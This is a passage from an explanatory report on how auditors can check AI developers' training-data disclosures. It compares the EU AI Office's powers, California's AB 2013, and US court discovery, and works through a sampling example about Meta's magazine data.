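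The Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents about a model and its training, evaluate the model with access to the source code, and order a provider to correct a problem or withdraw the model (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). It can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A recent amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but left these powers unchanged (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

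Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the EU asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some of these companies had not published a training-data summary.

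None of this guarantees that anyone will compare a summary with the corpus. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the provider used a particular work. Christoph's account of the Office's powers covers documents, models and source code but doesn't mention the training corpus, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the Office can order random draws from it. The Office's unit for the most powerful models is also small. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a November open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as computing use and evaluation results.

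Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required disclosures about the training data of generative AI systems released since January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the law covers, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, the collection dates and any use of synthetic data. The law accepts a high-level summary, with ranges for size, and doesn't expressly require a list of individual works. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. These categories are too broad for an auditor to calculate a useful ceiling.

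The developer xAI is challenging the law in court, arguing that it compels speech and threatens the company's trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block enforcement in March 2026, and an appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November, and the duty to disclose remains in force.

Enforcement is likely to be weaker than in the EU. AB 2013 doesn't name an enforcement agency, and Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to go through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. They also point out that full disclosure can expose a developer to copyright or privacy claims that cost far more. A developer may therefore decide that a vague summary is safer, so an auditor shouldn't treat a source's absence from the summary as evidence that the developer didn't use it.

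A lawsuit can give an auditor much deeper access. In US federal courts, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side ask to inspect, copy, test or sample the other's electronic records, and a judge can order this if the other side refuses. An expert for one side could ask for random draws as well as a list. The judge may limit the request to what is relevant and proportionate, and often restricts who may see the results.

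Random draws could help in the dispute over Meta's nine disclosed magazine issues, which Law360 covered. Suppose the court let an expert draw 300 passages at random from all the magazine text in Meta's corpus. If every passage came from the nine disclosed issues, at most about 1% of that text would come from other issues. If 100 came from other issues, the undisclosed share would be roughly a third. Either result would apply only to the magazine text that Meta had identified and opened to the draw.
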